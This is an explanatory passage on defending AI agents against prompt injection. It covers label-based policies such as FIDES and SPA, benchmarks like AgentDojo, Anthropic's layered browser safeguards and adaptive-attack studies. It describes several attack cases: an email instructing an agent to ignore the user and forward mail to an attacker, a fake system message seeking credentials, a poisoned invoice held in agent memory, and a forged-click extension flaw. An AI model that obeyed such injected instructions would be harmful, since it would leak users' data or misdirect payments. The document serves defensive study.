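{Ana, Ben, Cy} ⊔ {Ben, Cy, Dee} = {Ana, Ben, Cy} ∩ {Ben, Cy, Dee} = {Ben, Cy}

The join of two reader lists is their intersection, because a shorter list of readers is more restrictive. An integrity label can also be a list, naming everyone who could have written the data. The join of two such lists is their union, because anyone who could have written either document could have influenced the result.

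Reader lists also catch leaks that involve no attacker. In an example from Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered email. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who isn't allowed to see the figures yet, has also written to Alex. Once the agent has read both emails, anything it writes has the label {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so it can't send Marco a reply without asking Alex. If Priya had copied Marco in, the agent could send the reply without asking.

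### Labels in the agent loop

Tool results come with labels. For example, a mail tool can list an email's sender and recipients as its readers and mark the body as untrusted. The harness also labels the whole context with the join of the labels of all its messages. When the model proposes a tool call, nobody can tell which parts of the context influenced it, so the call inherits the label of the entire context. The tool's result then inherits the labels of the call, its arguments and any data the tool read.

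Restrictions therefore build up over a conversation. Once an untrusted email enters the context, every later call is untrusted, even if it has nothing to do with the email.

Before each tool call, a policy engine checks the labels against the rules for that tool. Costa and colleagues describe two basic rules. The trusted-action rule allows a consequential call, such as a payment, only if no untrusted data influenced it. In its strict form the rule covers every argument, but a developer can relax it to cover, for example, only a message's recipient and not its body. The permitted-flow rule allows data into a channel only if everyone who can read the channel may also read the data. The combined document above could go to a chat group of Ben and Cy, but not to one that includes Dee.

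The permitted-flow rule limits what an action can reveal, but injected text can still determine which action the agent takes. The trusted-action rule prevents this while leaving users free to share secrets on purpose. If only the user's request led to a call, the system can assume that the user meant to send the data to a new reader. In their tests, the researchers allowed a call to send an email or chat message if it satisfied either rule.

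### One malicious email under three designs

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise recent emails about a project and send the summary to their manager. One of the emails contains an instruction to ignore the user's request and send the top email in the mailbox to an attacker.

The planner is the part of the program that decides whether to query the model, call a tool or finish. A basic planner puts every tool result straight into the context, as the Codex loop does. The model then reads the malicious email along with the rest. If it then proposes a call that sends mail to the attacker, the harness carries it out.

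Adding labels to the basic planner stops the theft. The model may still act on the attacker's instruction, but the policy engine refuses the call because reading the emails has made the context untrusted and the attacker is not among the permitted readers. Unfortunately, the trusted-action rule also blocks the message to the manager, because the summary comes from the same untrusted context. The permitted-flow rule would let it through only if the manager was already entitled to read all the emails.

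FIDES gets the summary out by keeping the untrusted text away from the model that plans. The harness stores the emails in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. A second, quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the emails and writes the summary, and the harness stores this in another variable. In simplified form, the calls are:

```
read_emails(project)
query_llm("Summarise these emails", #read_emails_0)
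send_email(to = manager, body = #query_llm_0)
```

The harness replaces the variable name with the real summary only when it sends the message. The planning model's context contained nothing untrusted when it chose the tool and the recipient, so the policy engine accepts the call. The quarantined model may follow the malicious instruction, but it can only return text.

That text can still be wrong. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email that makes the quarantined model return an empty summary. An attacker could also try to make the model report that a late project is on schedule. If that worked, the manager would receive a false report from a trusted employee. Requiring the message body to be trusted would prevent this, but would also block every accurate summary of outside email.

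In 2023, Willison proposed this separation of a planning model from a quarantined one as the "dual LLM pattern". FIDES applies it selectively. It hides a value only if reading it would make the context's label more restrictive, so the planning model can still read trusted values. The planning model can also inspect a hidden variable, but the context then takes on that variable's label.

### Tasks whose steps depend on the data

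Variables work well for the summary because the agent can plan every step without reading the emails. Costa and colleagues call such a task data-independent: some single sequence of tool calls, ending in a response, solves it whatever the data turns out to be. If S(d) is the set of action sequences that solve the task when the connected systems hold data d, the condition is that the sets S(d) for all possible d have at least one sequence in common:

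⋂ S(d) ≠ ∅

All other tasks are data-dependent. One example is "read my three latest emails and, if one asks for a meeting, create the event". The agent has to learn something about the emails before it can decide whether to create an event.

The table shows what each design can complete under a rule that the planning model must base its tool calls on trusted sources.

| Task | Basic planner | Variables only | Variables and quarantined model | FIDES with restricted answers |
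|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward three emails to a colleague | Blocked | Completes | Completes | Completes |
| Summarise three emails and send the summary | Blocked | Cannot complete | Completes | Completes |
| Create an event if an email asks for a meeting | Blocked | Cannot complete | Cannot complete | Completes under a slightly looser rule |

For the meeting task, FIDES uses the quarantined model to check whether any email requests a meeting and limits its output to "true" or "false". The harness enforces this through constrained decoding, which restricts a model's output to a set format. The planning model reads the result and, if it is true, has the quarantined model extract the event details into a variable for the calendar tool.

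The context now contains untrusted data, but a policy can reasonably make an exception for a single bit because it is too small to hold an instruction. The label records the data's type as well as its source, so a policy can accept a true-or-false answer from an untrusted email and refuse free text from the same email. A policy can also accept a choice from a short menu of actions, such as "schedule a meeting" or "forward the email". The attacker can still influence which action the agent picks, so the menu must contain only actions the user would let an outsider trigger.

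### The AgentDojo benchmark

The researchers tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a prompt injection benchmark that Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues introduced in *AgentDojo* (2024). The original version had 97 realistic user tasks and 629 security test cases. Agents work in four simulated settings: an office workspace, a bank, a travel service and the chat application Slack. Each security test combines a user's task with an attacker's goal, such as sending money to the attacker's account.

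*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that the injected text appears where an outsider's text naturally would, such as in an email body or a file. Ordinary code then checks the simulated systems to see whether the attacker's email was sent or the money was transferred, which is more reliable than asking another model to judge.

The benchmark's creators described their original attacks as relatively simple. That is a serious weakness when testing filters, which adaptive attackers can learn to evade, but it matters less for FIDES because rewording an attack does not change its label.

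A bigger concern is that the labels came from the benchmark's own attacks. AgentDojo supplies no labels, so Costa and colleagues marked a data field as untrusted if at least one attack used it. This gave FIDES a complete list of the places an attack could come from, which no real company has. The results therefore show how well the design works when the labels are right, but give little evidence of how often they would be right in practice.

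### What FIDES stopped and what it cost

Without policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against the basic planner and 21 against FIDES. Twenty succeeded against the best probabilistic defence in the comparison, in which a model discards the tools it predicts it won't need. With suitable policies switched on, no attack succeeded against either FIDES or the basic planner, so the security came from the checks. The variables and the quarantined model are meant to recover some of the tasks that the checks would otherwise block.

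The zero comes from a manual review, whereas AgentDojo's own scoring counted three successful attacks on FIDES, all in Slack. The researchers found, for instance, that the benchmark counts an attempt to invite an outsider to Slack as a success even when the policy blocks the invitation. For all the planners, they also excluded attacks that only changed the wording of an answer, such as one that added praise for a travel destination. FIDES does not try to prevent these attacks, though a traveller might well object to the added praise.

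The next table shows the average share of tasks completed across the four settings when there was no attack. GPT-4o and o1 are older OpenAI models, and o1 is better at reasoning.

| Design | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic planner, checks off | 84.3% | 84.0% |
| FIDES, checks off | 60.6% | 77.6% |
| Basic planner, checks on | 41.9% | 44.4% |
| FIDES, checks on | 50.0% | 60.8% |

Costa and colleagues report that, under enforcement, FIDES's task completion rate is 8 percentage points higher than the basic planner's with GPT-4o and 16 points higher with o1, which means it completes about 19% and 37% more tasks, respectively. With checks off, FIDES loses 6.3 points with o1 and 23.7 points with GPT-4o, mainly because GPT-4o often used the variables and the quarantined model incorrectly or not at all.

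The 6.3-point figure is also a poor guide to how much security lowers the score, because there is no security guarantee with the checks off. Replacing an unprotected agent with a fully protected one would have lowered the score by about 23 points with o1 (from 84.0% to 60.8%) and by about 34 points with GPT-4o.

Newer models should recover some of this, but probably not all. Data-dependent tasks make up about 44% of the banking tasks and 43% of the Slack tasks, and the tested version of FIDES did not include restricted answers. With o1, FIDES completed 56.2% of the banking tasks, which is also the share that is data-independent. The match is partly a coincidence, since some data-dependent tasks succeeded through guesswork. Even so, a better model alone would have little room to improve on the banking tasks.

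Many of the blocked banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, such as scheduling a payment. Labels cannot distinguish these tasks from attacks, because a landlord's letter asking for higher rent and a fraudster's letter asking for money are both untrusted text that requests a payment.

Hiding data can also make an agent guess. In one banking task, the agent had to change the user's password if it found a suspicious transaction. It judged a transaction suspicious because the amount was large, and changed the password without reading the description, which was hidden in a variable. The benchmark scored the task as complete, and the agent's guess broke no rule.

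Travel was the one setting where the basic planner did better than FIDES under enforcement, by 75% to 68% with o1. Many travel tools are allowed to run in an untrusted context as long as they reveal no secrets, so the basic planner could use them freely while FIDES still had to work through variables.

### From research design to product

*Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (Microsoft, May 2026) announced that FIDES was available as an experimental feature of Agent Framework, Microsoft's toolkit for building agents. In its example, an agent sorts bug reports on GitHub. One report contains a fake system message telling the agent to read a file of credentials and post the contents as a public comment. The agent is allowed to read the file, but doing so makes its context private, and the commenting tool accepts only public data. The harness therefore blocks the comment or asks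 a person to approve it.

Microsoft has also worked with GitHub on labels that pass between systems. According to Microsoft, GitHub's MCP server can now mark content from public repositories as public and untrusted, and content from private ones as private and trusted. The labels are sent in a metadata field that MCP already has, so older clients can ignore them. An agent that has read both kinds of content cannot post publicly, which would have stopped Invariant Labs' attack through a GitHub issue. Invariant's remedy limited the agent to one repository per session, whereas labels still allow it to work across several private ones.

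Microsoft plans to propose a common format for such labels to the MCP community. Clients would still have to decide which servers' labels to accept, because a malicious server could mark its own output as trusted.

Developers can switch the feature on in an existing agent without changing the model, because the checks run in the harness. But they have to label each data source, and Microsoft treats any tool without a label as trusted and public. If a developer forgets to label a tool that fetches web pages, everything on those pages counts as trusted. This is the opposite of Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe defaults. Microsoft has asked developers whether unlabelled tools should count as untrusted instead, which would be safer but would block more calls until developers had labelled every tool.

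### SPA and stored memory

AgentDojo resets the agent after each task, but many real agents keep information between tasks. In an example from Girrens and Wang, a user asks an agent on Monday to fetch an invoice from Acme and remember the details. The invoice contains an attacker's bank account number and a hidden instruction. On Tuesday, the user asks the agent to pay the invoice they discussed. If the agent's memory doesn't preserve where the details came from, Monday's untrusted text can direct a payment.

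Their system, SPA, calls the planning model once per request, before any tool runs. The model writes a complete plan in a small language with six kinds of step: retrieve a stored result, call a tool, ask a quarantined model, display something, branch and loop. (According to Girrens and Wang, an earlier system, CaMeL, also turns the request into code first.) Ordinary code then calculates the label of each value in the plan and rejects the whole plan if any tool call would break a rule. A step inside a branch also inherits the label of the condition, so untrusted data cannot control whether a payment happens.

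SPA stores each result with its label and a short description. The next day's planning model receives the description but not the contents. On Tuesday, its input would mention a stored Acme invoice but would not include the hidden instruction. The account number would be retrieved only when the plan ran. It would still be marked as untrusted, so a payment tool that requires trusted input would reject it.

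To test this, Girrens and Wang split each of AgentDojo's 97 tasks into two to five successive requests, and called the result AgentDojo-MQ. They used a small OpenAI model, gpt-5.4-nano.

| Test | Label checks | Successful attacks | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Off | 0.4% | 53.0% |
| AgentDojo | On | 0.0% | 29.0% |
| AgentDojo-MQ | Off | 0.3% | 62.5% |
| AgentDojo-MQ | On | 0.2% | 35.3% |

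Attacks rarely succeeded even before the researchers switched on the label checks, because a model that plans before reading any data cannot take instructions from that data. On the original benchmark, four of 949 attacks succeeded without the checks and none succeeded with them, but the checks also cut the number of completed tasks by almost half. On AgentDojo-MQ, two of the attacks still counted as successes were runs in which SPA had rejected the plan, so the 0.2% attack success rate is partly a scoring error.

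The benefit of the label checks remains largely unmeasured, so these unfavorable figures don't settle whether the checks are worth their drawbacks. The test attacks mostly try to give the agent new instructions, which the fixed plan already defeats. The checks matter most when an attacker supplies a false value for a step the user did request, as with the bank account on the invoice. Girrens and Wang also acknowledge that their attack is a weak test of delayed attacks through memory.

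On the original benchmark, the label checks reduced the share of runs that reached execution from about 81% to about 37%. SPA rejected roughly 53% of runs, typically because the plan passed untrusted tool output to a tool that required trusted input. A single untrusted argument is enough for a rejection. In its tests, FIDES mostly ignored the integrity of arguments and checked only whether untrusted text had entered the planning model's context, which is a much easier check to pass.

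SPA also ends the request when it rejects a plan. It doesn't let the model revise the plan, because repeated attempts could turn an unsafe plan into one that happens to pass. FIDES reports a refused call to the planning model and lets it try something else. Some of the tasks SPA failed to complete may therefore have had a safe solution that another attempt could have found.

Hiding stored contents from the planning model reduced task completion much less. With the label checks off, letting the model see those contents raised completion only from 62.5% to 65.9%. A short description was usually enough for the model to retrieve an earlier result, which it did 95.4% of the time when one was available.

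### What the guarantees leave out

A label check depends on accurate labels and sound policies, and both FIDES and SPA assume that the people who deploy the agent have set these correctly. Costa and colleagues mention that a system could relabel a document from untrusted to trusted after an injection classifier has cleared it. This would unblock useful tasks, but an attacker who fooled the classifier would also get past the deterministic check.

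FIDES also trusts tool descriptions, so it would not have prevented the WhatsApp attack, in which a malicious server changed its tool's description. SPA has an optional mode that hides the descriptions of installed tools from the planning model. The model first describes the tools it needs, and the system then looks for installed tools that match. About three-quarters of runs failed at the matching stage, and the share of completed tasks on AgentDojo fell to 14.1%, or 6.7% with label checks.

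A correct policy can still allow a bad value into a permitted field. In the FIDES tests, the rule for sending money did not depend on where the account number came from. If the user asked the agent to pay an invoice, a trusted plan could pass the attacker's account number from a variable to the payment tool. SPA would block both that payment and a legitimate one.

*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) offers a compromise similar to Zheng and colleagues' field-by-field check. Trusted code examines one value from an untrusted source and releases it for use in one named field. A file path from an error log may fill the "path" field of a tool call, but it may not be used to choose the tool or mark the change as approved. In 400 test runs with a coding agent, the system allowed no unauthorised actions, and the agent completed 231 tasks safely. For invoices, such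 a check could accept an account number only if it matched the supplier's existing record. It would not help with a new supplier, and a valid file path can still point to the wrong file.

FIDES also does not prevent leaks through side channels. It guarantees explicit secrecy, meaning that it tracks secrets as they move from one place to another, but it does not track what an observer can infer from the agent's choices. Suppose an agent posts "hello" in a public channel only if a secret budget exceeds $1 million. The message contains no secret text, but anyone who sees it and knows the condition can infer that the budget exceeds $1 million. Timing and the size of network messages can also reveal information.

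A stronger property, noninterference, requires that secrets make no difference to what outsiders can observe. Costa and colleagues consider this too restrictive, because an agent that had read anything secret could no longer use any tool with publicly visible effects. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, object that FIDES's exceptions are hard to audit, since a reviewer cannot tell whether a yes-or-no answer was harmless or a leak. They built a small programming language for agents, with a computer-checked proof that it guarantees a form of noninterference, although information can still leak through whether a program finishes. Programmers must state explicitly in the code when they treat untrusted data as trusted, so a reviewer can find every exception. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, their agent resisted attack in all but two of 1,296 runs.

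The FIDES tests also checked only tool calls and treated the agent's answers to its user as harmless. A quarantined model summarising a malicious email together with internal files could therefore leak the files through an image link, as in EchoLeak. Microsoft now suggests treating links to unapproved hosts as public channels. The policy would also have to cover approved services that fetch content from other addresses, such as the one in Teams.

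### Capabilities that a compiler can check

FIDES checks an agent's actions while it runs. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) moves much of the checking earlier by having the agent write short programs in Scala 3. As in Hardy's remedy for the confused deputy, a program needs a capability to open a file or use the network. The compiler records which capabilities each piece of code could use, and rejects unsafe code before it runs.

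Secret files arrive in a wrapper called `Classified`. The agent can process the contents only with functions that hold no capabilities and therefore cannot write to a file or contact a server. The result stays in the wrapper. For example, an agent can have a trusted local model summarise a secret report and save the summary to another secret file, but code that would send the report over the network does not compile. The cloud model that writes the code never receives the secret. These restrictions protect the data even if the cloud model is malicious, and the compiler's check covers every input the program might receive.

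Odersky and colleagues ran 131 trials with each of two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and MiniMax M2.5, and no secret appeared in the agent's output when the wrapper was on. Without it, secrets stayed out of the output in 98.5% of trials with Claude and 91.6% with MiniMax. Writing typed code did little harm to performance on ordinary tasks. Scores on customer-service tasks were 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher than with normal tool calls, while the share of software problems solved fell from 43.3% to 41.7%.

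Those ordinary tasks show that models can write the required code, but they do not measure how much strict rules about untrusted data hinder an agent. The guarantee is also limited mainly to secrecy and permitted actions. An agent can still produce a wrong result, leak information through timing, or start an external program that the compiler cannot check.

Types and labels can work together. In *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), a sub-agent that reads untrusted data keeps its tools, and the labels determine which calls it may still make. This is more flexible than using a quarantined model with no tools.

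*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) derives an agent's capabilities from the user's request and checks the effects of each call just before it runs. Across eight benchmarks, the agent's task completion rate fell by at most three percentage points. However, the tested version can restore some calls that the version with the full guarantee would block, so this result does not apply to the full guarantee.

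## Claude in the browser: training and safeguards added around a model

FIDES and SPA both restrict what an agent may do once untrusted text could influence it. Such restrictions suit a browser agent poorly, because outsiders write almost every page it reads, and it usually has to read a page before choosing its next click. Anthropic's browser agent lets the model read pages directly and relies mostly on probabilistic defences, some trained into the model and others added around it.

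The agent is Claude for Chrome, a browser extension that runs on Anthropic's Claude models. Claude Cowork, another Anthropic product, can also use the browser. Anthropic says browsing raises the risk of prompt injection because any page, embedded document or advertisement may contain hidden instructions, and because a hijacked agent can do harm in many ways, since it can open web addresses, fill in forms, click buttons and download files.

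### The case for defences without guarantees

Probabilistic defences are attractive mainly because they leave the agent free to work. With OpenAI's o1 model, full protection under FIDES lowered task completion by about 23 percentage points, and SPA's label checks cut it by almost half. By contrast, a classifier that passes a harmless page delays the user only slightly, which matters for a task like comparing flights on five websites, where each step depends on what the agent found in the previous one.

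A trained model can also use the content of a text, which a label check does not examine. If a fraudster sends a letter imitating the landlord's, the model may detect that the account number differs from the one the user paid last month, although it may also miss the difference.

Probabilistic defences need less preparation too. A developer who forgets to label a data source in FIDES leaves a gap, whereas a scanner can examine any page that arrives. When the model gets better at resisting attacks, customers benefit without redesigning their systems.

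Real attackers also have a harder job than testers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a model released in July, says that its testers optimise their attacks against known scenarios and get many attempts at each. A real attacker usually doesn't know how the target has set up its agent, and every failed attempt increases the chance of detection. On this view, a defence can be worth having if it makes attacks succeed too rarely to justify the effort.

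However, attackers benefit from scale. Anthropic also notes that a single instruction on a public page can compromise any agent that reads it. If 100,000 agents read such a page and the attack works on 0.1% of them, the attacker hijacks 100 agents with one piece of text.

### One email and five layers

Anthropic illustrates the threat with a user who asks Claude to read recent emails and draft replies to any meeting requests. One email looks like a vendor's inquiry but contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, to forward confidential messages to an outside address. Several safeguards are meant to prevent such a leak.

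The first safeguard is a classifier that scans untrusted content as it enters the model's context. It looks for injected instructions in hidden text, manipulated images and deceptive buttons or windows. If it detects any, the model proceeds differently. Microsoft's Copilot had a classifier in the same position, and the EchoLeak attack got past it.

The second layer is the model's own training. Anthropic uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and its behaviour is adjusted according to how each try scores. Some of the tasks use simulated web pages that contain injected instructions, and the model is rewarded for identifying those instructions and refusing to follow them. This should help even when the instructions look urgent or official. If the training works, the model reads the white text, treats it as part of the email and continues drafting replies.

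A third layer checks what the model tries to do. In products with an auto mode, a second classifier examines each proposed tool call and blocks those that look dangerous. Forwarding confidential mail to a stranger is suspicious when the user asked only for drafts, so this classifier might stop the leak even if the first classifier missed the white text.

Site permissions, the fourth layer, limit which websites the agent may work on. Ordinary code can enforce them whatever the model outputs. They don't help in this example, because the user has to permit the mail site for the task and the stolen messages would leave through the same site.

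The last layer is the user, who can refuse an action when the agent asks for approval.

Most of this protection is built into Anthropic's products, so a company that builds its own agent on the same model does not automatically get it. After the release of Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026, VentureBeat warned buyers that the model comes without the browser safeguards when developers use it through Anthropic's API. The figures for the unprotected model are the relevant ones for these developers, unless they build and test their own safeguards.

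### Zero successes in 1,290 attempts

Anthropic built 129 simulated browser environments for the test that were not used in training the models. Professional red-teamers, who attack systems to test them, supplied the injections, and the attacker had ten attempts in each environment. Anthropic chose environments in which the agent would always encounter the attack, and used ordinary code to check whether the attack succeeded.

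The table gives the results for models that reason at length before acting. A scenario counts as broken if any of the ten attempts succeeded.

| Model | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Scenarios broken, no safeguards | Successful attempts, auto mode | Scenarios broken, auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 0.08% | 1 of 129 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |
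| Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |

These figures are good evidence that a developer can add a lot of protection after building a model. Almost a third of the attempts against Mythos 5 succeeded when its training was the only protection, and none succeeded against the same model once Anthropic switched on auto mode.

A model's own resistance to prompt injection can also improve quickly. Opus 5 came out eight weeks after Opus 4.8, and about an eighth as many attempts succeeded against it. Willison (2026) quotes Boris Cherny of Anthropic calling Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet" and ranking this above its other test scores. But resistance does not simply rise with general ability. Without safeguards, Sonnet 5 did better than Opus 5, and Mythos 5 did far worse.

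According to VentureBeat, the Opus 4.8 system card reported an attack success rate of 31.5% without safeguards and 0.5% with them. The July table gives the same rate without safeguards but 0.08% with them, so the difference probably comes from changes Anthropic seems to have made to the safeguards between the two documents. In 1,290 attempts, 0.5% is about six successes and 0.08% is about one.

The browser extension's original safeguards were less effective. In an earlier test with a different attacker, which had 100 attempts per environment, 8.0% of attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 without safeguards and 7.6% succeeded with the original ones. Improved safeguards reduced this to 1.4%. Anthropic still called a rate of around 1% a meaningful risk and wrote that "no browser agent is immune to prompt injection".

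Opus 5's 0% rate holds only with auto mode on, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Claude Cowork scans incoming content even without auto mode, but the browser results don't include this middle setting. Someone who uses Cowork without auto mode can only infer that the rate is between 0% and 3.70%.

A sample of 129 scenarios is also too small to show that the rate is zero. If auto mode failed in 2.3% of scenarios like these, a test of this size would still find no failures about one time in 20. Counting all 1,290 attempts would lower that figure from 2.3% to about 0.23%, but ten attempts in the same environment are not independent. Attacks unlike those in the test could succeed even more often.

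The browser results also omit how often auto mode blocks something the user wanted. A classifier can reduce successful attacks to zero by blocking too much, so a fair comparison with FIDES would need the share of tasks the agent completes in auto mode.

### Whether the layers fail separately

Anthropic argues that an attack has to defeat the scan of incoming data and the check on outgoing actions independently. If that were strictly true, the chance of an attack getting past both would be the product of their failure rates. EchoLeak showed that assuming this kind of independence was risky for Copilot's layers.

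The two checks look at different things, which is an advantage over two filters on the same text. But Anthropic turned both on together in the browser test, so the results don't establish whether they fail independently. Anthropic tested the scan alone in two other settings, where its effect varied widely. With Opus 4.8, the scan reduced successful attacks by about 70% when the agent was writing code (from 7.03% of attempts to 2.09%) but by only about 28% when the agent was operating a computer's graphical interface (from 7.14% to 5.11%).

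The scan therefore has no single failure rate to multiply by another. If the attacks that get past it are also unusually likely to get past the action check, more attacks will get through both than multiplying the rates would predict.

### From one attempt to fifteen

A separate test can be used to check the arithmetic of repeated attempts. The security company Gray Swan built it with the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and several model developers. Participants looked for attacks in 28 scenarios that involved coding, computer use and other tools. The organisers then selected 1,130 attacks that tended to work on more than one model. The Claude models were tested without added safeguards, while other companies' models ran through those companies' public services, which may have included some.

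A single attempt against Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time. If every attempt had the same chance and was independent of the others, the chance of at least one success in 15 would be:

1 − (1 − 0.002)^15 ≈ 3.0%

Anthropic reports a measured figure of 2.0%. The same calculation overestimates the result for other models too:

| Model | One attempt, measured | 15 attempts, calculated | 15 attempts, measured |
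|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 37.6% | 20.0% |

Rounding doesn't account for the whole gap. The lowest rate that rounds to 0.2% is 0.15%, and this would still give 2.2% after 15 attempts.

A likely explanation is that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose each attempt has a 5% chance of success in four scenarios out of 100 and never works in the other 96. The average is still 0.2% per attempt. After 15 attempts, the attacker has a 54% chance in each of the four weak scenarios, so the overall figure is about 2.1%. After 200 attempts it approaches its limit of 4%, whereas applying the 0.2% average to every scenario would give 33%.

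Anthropic's computer-use test shows the same effect in a more extreme form. The attacker had 200 attempts against Opus 5 in each of 14 scenarios, and 0.54% of the 2,800 attempts succeeded. All of the roughly 15 successes came from one scenario, where about 7.5% of attempts succeeded. If the scenarios had been equally difficult, the same overall rate would have produced at least one success in about nine of them.

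When some scenarios are easier to attack than others, the average after many attempts looks better, but anyone whose use resembles a weak scenario faces a higher risk than that average. An attacker who finds a weak scenario can also keep returning to it. A company choosing an agent would learn more from the share of scenarios broken and a description of them than from an average over all attempts.

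### Figures that don't belong in one table

In the Gray Swan test, Opus 5 had the lowest attack success rate of any model. Mythos 5 reached 2.6% after 15 attempts, and The Decoder reports 2.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5. The lowest rate for another company's model was 16.5%, for Meta's Muse Spark. The models faced the same attacks, so these figures are roughly comparable, although uncertainty about safeguards in the public services limits the comparison.

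VentureBeat compared what four companies had disclosed about their own tests by the spring of 2026. OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 a robustness score of 0.963 against known attacks through connectors (higher is better). Meta tested its separate guardrail software on AgentDojo, where it cut the attack success rate from 17.6% to 1.75%. Google described better resistance for Gemini 3 without giving a number. GPT-5.5's score can't be converted to a 3.7% attack success rate and compared with the 31.5% for Opus 4.8, because the attackers, the tasks and the scoring all differ.

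OpenAI later added injection results to its documentation for GPT-5.6. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that direct attacks in a chat rarely worked, while attacks through tools and outside content worked more often. The second kind is the one that matters for a browser agent.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes the model, released in September, as more resistant to injection than Opus 5. The model's *System Card* (2026) reports similar or better results on every injection test it includes, but warns that the model is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

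### Attackers who adapt to the defence

The most serious objection to all these figures is that a low attack success rate may reflect a weak attacker more than a strong defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences, some against injection and some against users who try to make a model break its own rules. The researchers, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other institutions, adapted their attacks to each defence. The adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12, although the success rates originally reported for most of them were near zero.

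One of the 12 was Spotlighting, the technique Microsoft uses to mark outside text. AgentDojo's standard attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and a similar defence, but adapted attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Nasr and colleagues also held an online competition in which more than 500 participants found hundreds of successful attacks on the same two defences. They conclude that testing against a fixed list of known attacks can make a weak defence look strong.

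The attackers in the study had ample computing power because the aim was to find out whether each defence could fail, not how much effort that would take. The study also tested the defences one at a time. Its results therefore don't carry over directly to a product with several layers of defence and a model that Anthropic has trained against injections for several generations. But they are a reason not to accept an attack success rate near zero without knowing how hard the attackers tried.

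Anthropic accepts this point and cites the study in its system card, but its July tests only partly meet the objection. In the computer-use test, the attacker optimised directly against the scenarios. In the coding test, Anthropic tested the new models with attacks developed against earlier ones. Attacks developed against Opus 5 itself might succeed more often than the 0.56% recorded in that test. Gray Swan's 1,130 attacks are also a fixed set, although the selection favoured strong ones. When the July card came out, Anthropic was still setting up a public bounty that would pay outsiders for successful attacks on Opus 5.

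*The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a case from August 2026 involving an Anthropic coding tool. The tool had scored 0.00% in a commissioned test but failed a researcher's targeted test more often than not, though the sample was small.

More training data will not necessarily make a model more resistant to prompt injection. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers used two automated tools to collect successful attacks on a small model, then trained a separate copy of the model to resist each collection. One tool found 7,132 attacks and the other 4,282. On 40 difficult tasks, new attacks hijacked the copy trained on the larger collection in up to 19 tasks and the copy trained on the smaller collection in up to 11.

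The test had only forty tasks, but the larger collection of attacks produced the weaker defence in three of the four setups the researchers tried. They suspect it contained many rewordings of the same few attacks. They then built a system that rewards varied attacks and trains the agent to check that each action serves the user's request. Standard attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time against agents trained this way, but attackers who kept revising their attempts still succeeded on up to 10% of the difficult tasks.

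Attackers can invent new kinds of attack, so a trained defence always depends partly on guesses about future attacks. Label checks don't depend on such guesses, so each kind of defence can make up for weaknesses in the other. A company might rely on classifiers for ordinary browsing and use a fixed rule for payments, where a single failure does a lot of harm and a few extra refusals are tolerable.

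### Clicks that no person made

In July 2026, the security firm Manifold Security reported a fault in Claude for Chrome that training could not have fixed, because it was in the code around the model. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the extension had nine built-in tasks, which it started when the user clicked, but it did not check that the click came from a person. Another extension in the same browser could forge a click and make Claude read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and calendar.

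In a prompt injection, the model receives an outsider's text and may recognise that it came from an outsider. Here, it received one of Anthropic's own built-in tasks, apparently from the user, so even a model with perfect resistance to injection would have carried it out. The scan for hidden instructions had no web page to flag, and a check on actions would probably not have blocked the task, because reading mail is normal for the agent.

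The extension was a confused deputy in Hardy's original sense. It had the user's access to mail and documents but could not determine whose request it was carrying out. The natural remedy is a deterministic check that the click is genuine, or a rule that blocks other extensions from triggering these tasks. Such a check would be invisible to users and remove no useful function, unlike most of the stricter boundaries that could have stopped EchoLeak.

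An attacker would first need to get an extension into the victim's browser. An extension already allowed to read Gmail wouldn't need Claude to do so. The flaw matters more for an extension with narrower permissions, which could use Claude's wider ones. After installing Claude, a user would have been wrong to judge such an extension safe by its own permissions.

Manifold rated the flaw high severity by default and critical when the user had turned on "Act without asking" mode. In that mode Claude read the data silently, while by default the user had a chance to notice a request they had not made. User approval was useful because it didn't depend on the model or the classifiers detecting anything wrong.

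### Approval fatigue

Approval protects people only if they read what they approve, and they are less likely to read requests that come often. Security researchers call this effect approval fatigue. Suppose an agent asks for approval 50 times a day and one request in 10,000 is malicious. On average, the user will approve harmless requests for about 200 days before a malicious one appears, and by then clicking "allow" is a habit.

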